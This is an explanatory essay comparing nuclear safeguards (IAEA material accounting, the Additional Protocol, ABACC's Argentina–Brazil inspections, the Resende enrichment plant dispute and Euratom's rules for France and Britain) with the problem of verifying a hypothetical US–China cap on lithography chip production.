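# Verifying Production Caps Between Capable States: What Carries Over from Nuclear Safeguards to Chip Lithography

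## Bans, caps and what an inspector compares against

In arms control, verification means finding out whether a state is keeping an agreement. Inspectors visit sites, count and measure what is there, and compare the result with what the agreement permits. Some agreements ban an item outright, so an inspector who finds a single one has found a violation. If an agreement instead caps the item at a hundred, the inspector must establish that there is a 101st, which may look exactly like the lawful ones and stand beside them in the same building.

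An *abstention* is a promise not to make or hold something at all. Inspectors check it against a *zero baseline*, meaning that none is permitted, so one confirmed find is enough to establish a breach. A *cap* is a promise to stay at or below an agreed number of something that both sides may lawfully make or hold, so finding one does not by itself establish a breach.

States have made most of their attempts at ambitious verification in nuclear arms control, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). We can compare that experience with a hypothetical cap under which the United States and China would each keep chip production on lithography scanners (the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers) at or below an agreed number. Both states would still make chips lawfully, and each would have reason to doubt the other's figures.

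### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the measures inspectors use to check that nuclear material stays in its permitted use. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, every member apart from five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The usual arrangement, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

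Inspectors start from a *declaration*, the state's own account of its sites, stocks and production. In nuclear safeguards, plant operators keep running accounts of their nuclear material, the state passes them on, and inspectors check them. Baker explains that a declaration is useful even when it is false, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. If a state reports how many missiles are at each base, a visit to one base can show that the report is wrong. If it reports only a national total, inspectors need to know about many of the bases before they can contradict it. The same would be true of a cap on machines or chips.

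Without a declaration, an inspector has nothing to test. The IAEA drew no conclusion for 2024 about 15 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. All 15 had an old form of protocol meant for countries with little or no nuclear material. According to another IAEA report, that form suspends the state's duty to submit an initial report and the agency's right to verify.

Inspectors need to know how large a discrepancy matters. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) uses the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The figure allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235, which is about 0.7% in nature.

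| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times are for a state that has already built the necessary plants and tested the process. The IAEA uses them to decide how often to inspect, aiming to notice a diversion before the state could finish a weapon. This typically means visiting every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Baker records complaints that both the official quantity and the conversion times are too lenient. Critics say that a weapon might need only between an eighth and a half of the official quantity, and that modern enrichment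 plants work faster than the conversion times allow for.

Measuring everything at every visit would be expensive and, in radioactive areas, dangerous. Inspectors therefore rely on *containment and surveillance*. They measure a stock, close it in a container with a tamper-indicating seal or leave it in view of a camera, and check the seal or the recording when they return. If nobody has touched the material, the earlier measurement is still valid. Inspectors call this unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*.

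The IAEA has had no access to some key Iranian sites since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. The agency warned that the longer Iran's declared stocks went unverified, the greater the risk that it would be unable to give assurance about them (IAEA, 2025). A year after the attacks, when an interim peace accord raised hopes that inspectors would return, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said they would first check whether the old seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

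In *environmental sampling*, inspectors wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material. A few particles of highly enriched uranium in a building where the state declared none can contradict the declaration, even if the material itself was removed years ago.

The accounts themselves rest on the *material balance*, which compares what the books say a plant should hold with what inspectors and operators actually measure there. The difference is *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

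MUF = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. According to its books, 105 kg should remain, but the measured closing stock is 103 kg. MUF is then 100 + 40 − 35 − 103 = 2 kg, a quarter of a significant quantity. Someone may have taken it, or the scales and assays may be slightly off (at large plants, measurement error alone can hide more than a bomb's worth). One year's figure is not enough to tell which. Safeguards analysts also keep a cumulative total, because a 2 kg shortfall every year for four years adds up to a full significant quantity. Random errors tend to cancel over time, but repeated small thefts add up, and so do the errors of a badly calibrated instrument.

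The amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) that the IAEA expects also depends on the material's form. For separate, identifiable items such as fuel assemblies, it expects exactly zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. For powders, liquids and gases, it expects some MUF. A lithography scanner would count as a separate, identifiable item.

The equation can show that recorded material has been removed, but it cannot by itself detect material that was never recorded, and this limitation would matter under a cap. Suppose the same plant makes another 10 kg, keeps it out of the books, and sends it out by a route that nobody records. The recorded increases and decreases and the closing stock stay the same, so MUF does not change.

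The IAEA has three separate objectives in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. In the *Safeguards Glossary*'s example of undeclared production, an operator puts unrecorded uranium targets into an inspected reactor, irradiates them to make plutonium, and removes them.

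### Where the zero lies

Most of what nuclear safeguards inspectors handle is lawful. The NPT preserves its members' right to produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and it sets no ceiling on how much material they may hold. In 2024, safeguards covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and the IAEA reports that the amount of material keeps growing. Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through a joint agency called ABACC, hold many significant quantities between them.

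Iran is an extreme case. Before the June 2025 attacks, it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. That stockpile contained roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, although Iran was not permitted any nuclear weapons. The numerical limits on Iranian enrichment came from a separate 2015 agreement, which is now defunct.

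A safeguards agreement sets a limit of zero on weapons use, unexplained loss and undeclared sites, but not on the amount of nuclear material a state may hold.

The rule bans use in weapons but not all military use. A state may, under an arrangement with the IAEA, withdraw material from safeguards for a purpose such as submarine propulsion. The IAEA counts any removal of material for weapons "or for purposes unknown" as diversion, so inspectors need to find only that material is gone and that the state cannot account for it, without having to find a bomb.

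Under a chip cap, inspectors could not compare use against a limit of zero, because no use would be forbidden. The wafer that takes a factory over its quota in December is physically the same as one it made in January and goes to the same customers, so inspectors could not identify it by its form or purpose. Environmental sampling would be much less useful, at least at declared sites, because traces of a lawful product show only that production took place, which the site has already declared.

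The standard of zero unexplained loss carries over well, especially for things that inspectors can count one by one. If each side declares a list of numbered machines and one is missing, the side that declared it has to explain where it went. But a missing machine supports a weaker conclusion than eight missing kilograms of plutonium, which could be a bomb. The missing machine breaches the accounting rules, but whether it also breaches the cap depends on how close the state was to its limit and what the machine is now doing.

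A cap prohibits production at undeclared sites only if the negotiators write that in. If an agreement fixed a national total and let production happen anywhere, inspectors would have to find every factory before they could add up the output. If it instead confined permitted production to declared sites, any production elsewhere would be a violation whatever its size, and finding one case would be enough to show a breach, as under a ban. Some nuclear arms agreements already do something similar. Baker lists rules that allow certain equipment, such as missiles, only in certain locations.

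### Correct, complete and under the limit

An inspector checks whether a state's declaration is *correct*, meaning that the declared sites hold and make what the state says, and whether it is *complete*, meaning that the state has left nothing out. These two checks are enough for a ban, because any forbidden item the inspector finds is a violation. Under a cap, the inspector also has to check whether the total is below the limit.

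Inspectors can check the correctness of a declaration by random sampling. If an operator has secretly emptied ten of the 100 sealed cans in a store, an inspector who opens 20 at random has about a 90% chance of opening at least one empty one. That is close to the IAEA's own standard for the most sensitive material, which Baker puts at 90 to 95%. Because the operator does not know which cans the inspector will choose, he cannot limit his cheating to cans that will stay closed.

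Sampling requires a list to draw from. Inspectors cannot find a can in an undeclared building by sampling declared cans, even if they open all 100. To check that the list is complete, they have to search the country without a list to guide them, and there is no natural point at which to stop.

The IAEA reports the two findings separately. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it concluded this only for *declared* material, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activities. It reached the same limited conclusion for 31 states that had no protocol.

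Checking whether a total is under a cap takes more than adding up the declared items, because any uncertainty about undeclared items is also uncertainty about the total. For example, a state with a cap of 100 machines might declare 97, and inspectors might confirm all 97. If they can also rule out more than two hidden machines, the state is in compliance. If they can only rule out more than ten, the true total is between 97 and 107, and they cannot tell whether it exceeds the cap.

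Now suppose inspectors find one hidden machine. That would be enough to prove a violation of a ban, but under the cap it proves only that the declaration was false, because the proven total of 98 is still within the cap. Unless the agreement makes concealment itself a violation, the state can apologise, correct its list and say that it never exceeded the cap.

In his preface to Krass (1985), *Verification*, a study of arms control between the superpowers, Frank Blackaby wrote that total certainty is unobtainable, so one has to ask what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. Nuclear safeguards have a disputed answer, the significant quantity, because physics sets a rough minimum for the material a bomb needs. Physics sets no such threshold for surplus chips, so the parties to a chip cap would have to choose a figure and defend it at home, and they would probably disagree about it.

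### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq showed that a state's accounts can be sound but incomplete. Grossi, years before he became head of the IAEA, said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, yet it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the facilities that inspectors were visiting. Baker judges that the programme came close to success. Outsiders discovered it only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

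The inspectors had been doing roughly what they were supposed to do. Comprehensive agreements covered all nuclear material in principle, but their negotiators had built the procedures around declared sites. Baker collects several explanations from the literature and notes that most come with little evidence. According to these explanations, negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to spot and report secret plants, and they thought most countries could not build a complete fuel cycle alone. Far-reaching access was also politically unacceptable at the time, and the IAEA had no good method for finding hidden sites.

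Part of the repair needed no new treaty. The IAEA concluded that it already had powers it had not been using, including environmental sampling. It also required states to hand over the design of a new plant earlier. It had previously asked for preliminary information 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but from 1992 it asked for this information as soon as the state decided to build.

The rest required new consent from states. The IAEA's governing board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997, and each state decides whether to adopt it. States that do must also declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, other buildings on nuclear sites, and the manufacture of key equipment such as enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country, although a state that cannot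 grant access may offer a nearby location instead.

Of the nuclear safeguards provisions, the requirement to report equipment manufacture seems most relevant to chips. It lets inspectors track the supply of machines as well as their output, which could help them detect a secret enrichment plant because the plant would need centrifuges.

Even with wider access, inspectors need to know where to go. According to Baker, the IAEA learns of suspect places mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and has no comprehensive method of its own for finding hidden plants. Two rivals under a chip cap would have their own intelligence services, but each would have some reason to doubt the other's evidence. Access for neutral sampling or inspection would help turn a suspicion into a finding that third parties could accept.

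Such findings can come very late. Baker reports that inspectors using protocol powers took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. The IAEA has since concluded that three undeclared locations belonged to a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, but it could not determine whether the related material remained outside safeguards. Two decades on, the agency could tell that Iran's declaration had been incomplete, but not by how much. That is a serious finding in an abstention regime, but an inspector trying to add up a total would also need to know the amount left out.

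Access is also easier to lose than to gain. By March 2025 the IAEA had gone four years without a visit under the protocol in Iran, which had stopped applying it but maintained that its declarations were complete (IAEA 2025). Iran also stopped applying the rule on early design information, and in November 2026 it had still not let inspectors enter one enrichment plant or see the plant's plans, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

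Baker's review of the historical record through 2023 found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems: comprehensive agreements with Additional Protocols, the later US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties, and the global sensor network for detecting nuclear tests. These systems faced at most a few serious attempts at violation and detected them all. Earlier safeguards did much worse on completeness. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities under comprehensive agreements, and the IAEA did not detect them through those safeguards. The same agreements did well on correctness. Baker knows of no state that tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, and the first inspections in North Korea showed that the state had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

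This record may look better than it is, because a perfectly kept secret would not appear in it. Baker argues, however, that governments often have reasons to reveal a successful weapons programme and that new leaders sometimes expose old ones. He also calls the Additional Protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work, because hardly any state has pursued a bomb while under one. There is even less evidence on numerical limits. Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried to keep strategic forces far above a treaty limit, so inspectors have never had to catch the violation that would matter most under a cap.

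## ABACC: checking that Argentina and Brazil make no nuclear weapons

Argentina and Brazil both have uranium enrichment plants, and each sends inspectors into the other's to check that nothing made there goes into a weapon. The inspectors work for ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, based in Rio de Janeiro. From 1985 to 1990, the two countries' presidents issued joint declarations on nuclear policy, and delegations toured each other's enrichment plants. In 1991, before either country had joined the NPT, the two governments turned these declarations into binding agreements.

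### The promise and the accounts

Under the Bilateral Agreement of July 1991, both countries promise to use their nuclear material and plants only for peaceful purposes. *Regional Arrangements* (Marzo, 2004), written by a senior ABACC officer, lists what this rules out: testing, making, acquiring, storing or deploying a nuclear weapon, or helping anyone else to do so. If one side commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the agreement.

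The ban also covers nuclear explosives for civil purposes, such as excavation. Nobody can tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a bomb by technical means, so the two governments gave up both for as long as that remains true. If they had allowed the peaceful kind, an inspector who found a device would have had to prove what its owner meant to do with it. Banning both kept the baseline at zero. The parties to a chip cap could not do the same, because they want to keep making the lawful product.

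A second treaty, the Quadripartite Agreement, brings in the IAEA. The two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed it in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994. The agreement (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991; also INFCIRC/435) applies safeguards to all nuclear material in all nuclear activities, including those at military sites. The IAEA must check ABACC's findings with its own measurements. In a talk from the 1990s (*Afternoon Session*), Marzo described inspecting a centrifuge enrichment plant on a Brazilian navy base, where military rank and unrelated secrets caused many practical difficulties.

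The Common System of Accounting and Control is the set of rules for the accounts. To get a licence, a plant operator must describe the plant's layout and capacity, how material moves through it, and the instruments that measure the material. The operator then keeps books and takes stock at set intervals. The national authority sends ABACC each month's changes within 20 days of the end of the month, and a full balance within 20 days of each stocktaking. It must also give 20 days' notice of larger transfers. ABACC passes the accounts on to the IAEA. A separate manual for each plant sets how often inspectors visit, based on the kind and amount of material and how quickly someone could turn it into a weapon.

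### One inspection from start to finish

ABACC has a small permanent technical staff. For each inspection it draws inspectors from a list of about 50 in each country, most of whom work for national safeguards authorities, laboratories or nuclear plants. Argentines inspect in Brazil and Brazilians in Argentina. Marzo said that ABACC tries to pair a safeguards specialist with someone who has designed or run the same type of plant, because the second person is more likely to notice an undeclared change to the layout.

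*30 years of ABACC*, by Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, describes the inspection routine, which starts in Rio. Staff there brief the inspectors on the plant and on open questions from earlier visits. The staff also give them working papers that list the stock at the last inspection, the changes since then, and the stock that should be there now. The inspectors agree on what to measure, decide how many items to sample, and collect their seals, flasks and instruments.

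At the plant, inspectors first check the operator's books against the reports ABACC has received. This step compares only documents, so it would miss a false entry that appears in both. They then count the items and read their identification marks, weigh some of them, and use non-destructive assay, which identifies the material in a closed container from the radiation it gives off. They also check the operator's measuring equipment, because a badly set scale could make a false record look right. ABACC sends some samples to a laboratory in the other country for more exact analysis, so neither Argentina nor Brazil tests its own material.

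A cheat might replace a broken seal with a copy, so ABACC also checks the seals themselves. Marzo explained that ABACC puts a distinctive pattern, which he called a fingerprint, inside each metal seal and photographs it before use. When an inspector brings the seal back, staff cut it open and compare the pattern with the photograph.

The table shows what inspectors compare each finding with. The 2020 figures come from Marzo and colleagues, and the 2023 figures come from *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024).

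| Step | Compared with | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the books | The state's reports to ABACC | | |
| Item count | The operator's list | | |
| Weighing | The recorded weight | 177 | 179 |
| Non-destructive assay | The recorded material | 650 | 741 |
| Laboratory samples | The recorded uranium content and enrichment | 34 | 42 |
| Swipe samples | Zero particles that the declaration cannot explain | 38 | 55 |
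| Seals applied | Zero signs of opening | 805 | 862 |
| Cameras in use | Zero unrecorded movements | 34 | 39 |
| Material balance | Zero loss, within measurement error | | |

Inspectors do not search for a bomb at any step in this routine. In the first five rows, they compare a finding with a record. The record may show any amount, so these checks would work equally well under a cap. Of the four rows with zeros below them, only the one for swipe samples depends heavily on the ban. A cap would need another row at the bottom, where inspectors compare the verified total with the permitted one.

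The inspectors begin the evaluation by reporting what they found, whether the checks were adequate and what remains unexplained. Their report has to be thorough because they then return to their ordinary jobs. The permanent staff in Rio review it and tell the national authority the result. They follow up any discrepancy at once, and more urgently if the material or the plant is more sensitive. A discrepancy that nobody can resolve may become an "anomaly", which goes to ABACC's governing commission of two members from each country. The commission informs the state concerned, which must correct the problem.

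The IAEA's technical conclusion for each accounting area is the amount of material unaccounted for over the period, along with the accuracy of that figure. Its governing board then has to decide whether a shortfall is serious. If the board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, it can report the state, and according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a case of non-compliance would go to the UN Security Council. This outside route matters because Argentina and Brazil each have two members on ABACC's commission, so neither can outvote the other. A strictly bilateral US–China agreement would have no outside route, and both countries hold a veto on the Security Council.

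### How much rests on goodwill

Marzo gave one example of an anomaly. An operator refused to supply some information, and the inspectors reported that they could not reach a conclusion about the plant. ABACC's staff faxed the commission, one of its members told his foreign minister, and the minister told the president, who ordered the operator to cooperate. ABACC had the information within a week. Marzo contrasted this with the IAEA, where a problem could wait three months for a board meeting and take years to settle.

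He also described access that went beyond the written rules. Argentina had abandoned a half-built plutonium separation plant near Buenos Aires. The site held no nuclear material, so Argentina had no duty to declare it, but ABACC asked to see it and inspectors confirmed that work had stopped. Marzo admitted that he could not name an article giving ABACC the right to follow up, for example, a suspicion raised in the press, but he was sure it would get access if it had a good reason. He thought secret work was unlikely to stay secret because each country's nuclear community was so small that everyone with the relevant skills knew everyone else.

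Marzo was speaking about his own organisation at a time when both governments wanted it to succeed, and he said he did not know what would happen if relations went bad. When an operator refused, the matter reached a president who wanted to resolve it, but under a chip cap the president might have ordered the refusal. A chip cap would also lack the small community, since the chip industries of the United States and China are too large for their engineers all to know one another.

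ABACC's access was limited even in good times. Marzo expected both countries to refuse if the IAEA asked to visit a factory that makes centrifuges, because such a factory never handles nuclear material. The Additional Protocol requires states to declare these factories, but according to NTI, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, accepted the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the protocol in 2011. A chip agreement modelled on ABACC alone would let inspectors check declared production well, but they would learn much less about where the chipmaking machines go.

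### A large stock and no ceiling

The 114 inspections in 2020 took 889 inspector-days, including preparation and report-writing, an average of just under eight inspector-days each. For 2025, ABACC lists 75 facilities, 119 inspections, 98 inspectors and 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material.

That last figure can include low-enriched uranium, which would need much more enrichment before it could be used in a weapon, so it does not mean that material for 4,780 bombs is ready for use. It is still a very large lawful stock for two countries that are allowed no nuclear weapons.

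The rules also allow the stock to grow. Marzo and colleagues report that over ABACC's first 30 years, the uranium under its control tripled and the plutonium rose fivefold, while its staff stayed the same size. Inspectors recorded and checked these increases like any other entry. Under a cap on stocks, the same increases might have been a violation. ABACC therefore has decades of practice in measuring lawful stocks held by two capable states, but it has never had to tell either of them that its stock was too large.

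The Quadripartite Agreement does contain a small numerical cap. At ABACC's request, the IAEA will exempt some material from safeguards, provided that the total exempted in each country never exceeds certain limits. For plutonium and enriched uranium together, the limit is one kilogram, which the parties calculate by a *counting rule*, an agreed convention for what counts toward a cap and by how much:

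- Plutonium counts at its full weight.
- Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment, so 5 kg at 20% counts as 1 kg.
- Uranium enriched to less than 20%, but above the natural level, counts at its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. It takes 80 kg at 5% to count as 1 kg (80 × 5 × 0.05²).

The rule measures different materials on a single scale, according to how useful they would be in a weapon. A chip cap that covered several grades of chip would need a similar scale. The IAEA grants each exemption itself, so it can check whether a country is under the limit by adding up what it has granted, without searching for the exempted material. But this works only because all other nuclear material must stay in the accounts. If a country could lawfully hold undeclared material, the IAEA could learn very little from the list of exemptions.

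### Resende: verifying around a hidden machine

In early 2004, IAEA inspectors arrived at Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and found parts of it covered up. Brazilian officials said they were protecting industrial secrets and did not have to disclose every detail of the process, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. The secrets concerned the centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the uranium-235. Inspectors could watch uranium arrive and leave but could not see many of the centrifuge parts.

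The 1991 negotiators had foreseen this kind of dispute. Under Article 44 of the Quadripartite Agreement, a state may ask for a separate accounting area around any process step that involves sensitive technology. Inspectors then measure what crosses the boundary. A state may also let the IAEA view sensitive design documents on the state's own premises instead of handing them over.

The dispute was about how much inspectors needed to see besides the boundary. In October 2004 Brazil offered to let them view the pipes and valves while panels hid the other components, and they visited on those terms the next day. IAEA technicians returned from 16 to 18 November to verify the design, although the agency was still assessing its inspection approach a week later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions* dates the final agreement to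 that November. The October visit suggests that the two sides agreed to let inspectors see the pipes and valves but not the whole machine.

Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium containing 7.1 kg of uranium-235. It sends out 100 kg of enriched uranium containing 4 kg of uranium-235, and 900 kg of depleted uranium containing 3.1 kg. If nothing has built up inside the plant, what goes in matches what comes out, in both total weight and uranium-235. Inspectors can check this without knowing how the centrifuges work. If the enriched uranium contained only 3.5 kg of uranium-235, they would want to know where the other half-kilogram went.

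Unrecorded uranium would not show up in this balance or any other, which is why the pipes and valves matter. If inspectors can trace the pipework, they are more likely to notice a connection that leads somewhere undeclared.

Critics thought this was too little. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argues that the amount of material unaccounted for could be considerable at Resende, though it had been fairly small at Brazil's earlier pilot plant. It also questions the official reason for the panels and suggests that Brazil was hiding where its centrifuges came from. A German centrifuge expert arrested in Brazil in 1996 was wanted in Germany for selling designs to Iraq, and the article cites evidence that he and others had helped Brazil too. If so, the panels hid evidence about past technology transfers that the boundary measurements could not have revealed.

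Scale is a serious problem for a ban, because the measurement uncertainty grows with the plant while the amount of material needed for a bomb stays the same. With a measurement error of 1%, a plant that took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium a year would have an uncertainty of about 7 kg of uranium-235. At 1,000 tonnes, the uncertainty would be 71 kg, nearly one significant quantity. Scale could matter less for a cap. If the parties agreed that exceeding a production limit by 3% did no harm, a 1% error would be tolerable at a plant of any size.

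Measuring around a secret machine therefore does not depend on a zero baseline. Inspectors can add up what crosses a boundary and compare it with a production limit as easily as with the operator's books. At Resende, though, they were helped by a rule that all uranium pure enough to enrich must be in the accounts, so an undeclared cylinder of it is a breach wherever it turns up. A chip cap would not automatically include such a rule for blank silicon wafers, which are ordinary goods, so an extra supply would be allowed unless negotiators wrote a rule against it.

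How much the panels would hinder inspectors also depends on what the cap limits. Inspectors could do much of their work from outside the panels if the cap limited output. A cap on the number or capacity of machines would be harder to verify, because the panels would hide the machines.

### Submarine fuel

Brazil intends to build a nuclear-powered submarine, a military use that the ban on weapons does not prohibit. Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement replaces ordinary safeguards with special procedures while nuclear material is used for the propulsion of "any vehicle, including submarines and prototypes".

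The state must tell the IAEA, through ABACC, what it plans to do, and must make clear that the material will not go into a weapon while the special procedures apply. The state and the IAEA then agree on when those procedures begin and end and what the state will report. Until the material returns to other nuclear work and ordinary safeguards resume, the state keeps the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition. The arrangement cannot require the IAEA's approval of the military activity or give the IAEA classified knowledge.

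Article 13 is the closest that ABACC's rules come to a permitted military quantity. The military holds the material and uses it lawfully, and the IAEA has a figure for the amount. The article sets no maximum, but the parties could add one to make it a cap.

Such a cap would be harder to check than the flow through Resende, because a reactor consumes part of its fuel. Suppose 500 kg of uranium went into a submarine and 485 kg came back. The reactor might have used up the missing 15 kg, or someone might have removed it. To tell which, inspectors would need to know how hard the reactor had run and for how long, and a navy would probably want to keep that secret. Without that information, inspectors could measure the uranium that went in and came back, but they would have to rely largely on the state to explain the difference.

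Brazil and the IAEA have no model to copy in their talks on these procedures. Silva (2023) argues that the safeguards agreements already deal with submarine fuel, so the non-proliferation rules have no gap, but accepts that nobody had yet drawn up model special procedures. That argument may settle the legal question, but inspectors still have no agreed method.

The submarine is far behind schedule. In 2009 Brazil gave ABACC and the IAEA technical details of a prototype reactor planned for 2014, with a submarine to follow by 2021, and ABACC officials drew attention to Article 13. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the submarine is now due in 2038 and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. The special procedures may have to be ready sooner, because Article 13 also applies to the prototype.

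## Euratom: checking declared use in states with and without nuclear weapons

Brazil and the IAEA are still working out how to treat nuclear material that a military lawfully holds, but European inspectors have worked alongside such material for decades. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, covers every member state of the European Union. One of them, France, has nuclear weapons, as does the United Kingdom, which Euratom inspected until the end of 2020. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2007*, the system dates from the late 1950s and was meant to make trade in nuclear material easier within the Community. It covers all civil material, whether or not the government also makes nuclear weapons.

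### Articles 77 and 84

The inspectors work for the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty (*Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016) requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". The users are the companies and laboratories that hold the material. If a company declares that a batch of plutonium is for reactor fuel, inspectors check that it is still in store or has gone into fuel. The Commission must also enforce any conditions it has accepted from a foreign supplier, such as a promise of peaceful use.

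Article 84 forbids inspectors to discriminate between materials because of their intended use, but it exempts material that is undergoing special processing for defence, and processed material that the military keeps in its own establishments under an operational plan. On this wording, uranium intended for a weapon is not exempt until the special processing starts.

Euratom checks whether material is used as declared, whereas the IAEA checks whether a state without nuclear weapons is using material in a weapon, which is a violation even if the state declares it. The table compares Germany, which both organisations inspect, with France.

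| Event | Germany, under the IAEA's test | France, under Euratom's test |
|---|---|---|
| Civil plutonium disappears | Possible diversion | Possible diversion |
| A company declares plutonium as fuel, but it goes into a weapon | Violation | Violation |
| The government makes plutonium for weapons in a defence plant | Violation | Lawful and outside inspection |

Euratom's inspectors have stronger legal powers than ABACC's. They have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission can ask the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. The Commission can also punish a company directly, with penalties ranging from a warning to taking away its nuclear material. A US–China agreement could copy the access rules but would have no such court to enforce them.

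### France, Britain and the unknown total

Euratom is a regional safeguards system that, like ABACC, has a zero baseline, but only for 26 of the EU's 27 members. Those 26 have promised under the NPT not to make nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects them alongside Euratom. France may make any amount of weapons material, as Britain could throughout its membership. In those two countries, the limit of zero applied only to civil material leaving its declared use.

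Euratom could still hold both governments to that limit. A missing container of civil plutonium had to be explained in France just as in Germany. This is good evidence that accounting for declared material does not depend on a state's promise not to build nuclear weapons, since Euratom did this accounting for decades in states that lawfully built them.

Euratom could not work out how much material either state held in total, because Article 84 kept inspectors away from defence stocks. The 2007 report puts Britain's military stock at 22 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 3.2 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. The plutonium alone comes to 400 significant quantities. If a treaty had capped Britain's total plutonium, Euratom could have checked only the civil part.

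Article 80 is the closest the treaty comes to limiting stocks. It lets the Commission require an operator to deposit surplus fissile material in a supervised store. However, the article doesn't specify how much material counts as surplus, and the operator can have the material back on request.

The same gap explains why the NPT exempted the civil plants of the five nuclear powers from IAEA inspection. Checking that civil material stayed out of weapons seemed pointless when these states could lawfully make unlimited amounts for weapons elsewhere. Non-weapon states complained that the exemption put their industries at a disadvantage, so all five powers later made voluntary agreements that let the IAEA inspect some civil sites. Britain's agreement allowed the government to withdraw material from safeguards for national security reasons, and the government published the withdrawals. After Euratom's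 inspections ended, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, took over the country's safeguards accounts and reporting to the IAEA.

A chip cap that exempted military production would leave inspectors in Euratom's position. They might verify every civil factory and still not know the national total. The parties could cap civil production alone, but each could then exceed the intended limit by making more chips in military factories. They would also need a rule for chips that move between the two sectors.

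### Plants with civil and military customers

Some plants serve both sectors in the same building. The rules for them are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which replaced Regulation 302/2005 on 6 July 2025. Some of the old reporting forms remain in use until October 2028. The European Commission (2025) reports that an evaluation found the old rules were becoming less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear industry had changed.

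The regulation requires operators to do the following:

- describe a new plant in outline as soon as they have settled the main design options, and in full at least 200 days before nuclear material arrives
- report each month's changes in stock within 15 days of the end of the month
- take a physical inventory every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between inventories, and report the material balance within 30 days
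- report any suspected loss without delay, along with any unexpected change that would let someone remove material

Operators must also keep estimates of their random and systematic measurement errors.

In France, the regulation does not apply to plants, parts of plants or materials that the government has assigned to defence, but it does apply to civil material in mixed plants. Some mixed plants switch between civil material and material that may go to defence, while others handle both at once. Operators of both kinds must describe the plant's design to the Commission and keep full accounts of the civil material, but if a plant handles both materials at once, its operator may withhold some design details for national security. For material that may later go to defence, the Commission and France agree on special procedures, under which inspectors may see specially prepared records instead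 of shipping documents.

Inspectors therefore have to balance the civil accounts of a plant they may not be able to see in full. An operator might fill a gap in the civil stock by borrowing identical material from the defence stock on inspection day. Under a cap, a factory could cheat more simply, by recording any output beyond its civil quota as military. Inspectors would have to follow those chips to a military user, or count all the factory's output toward the cap, whoever the customer was.

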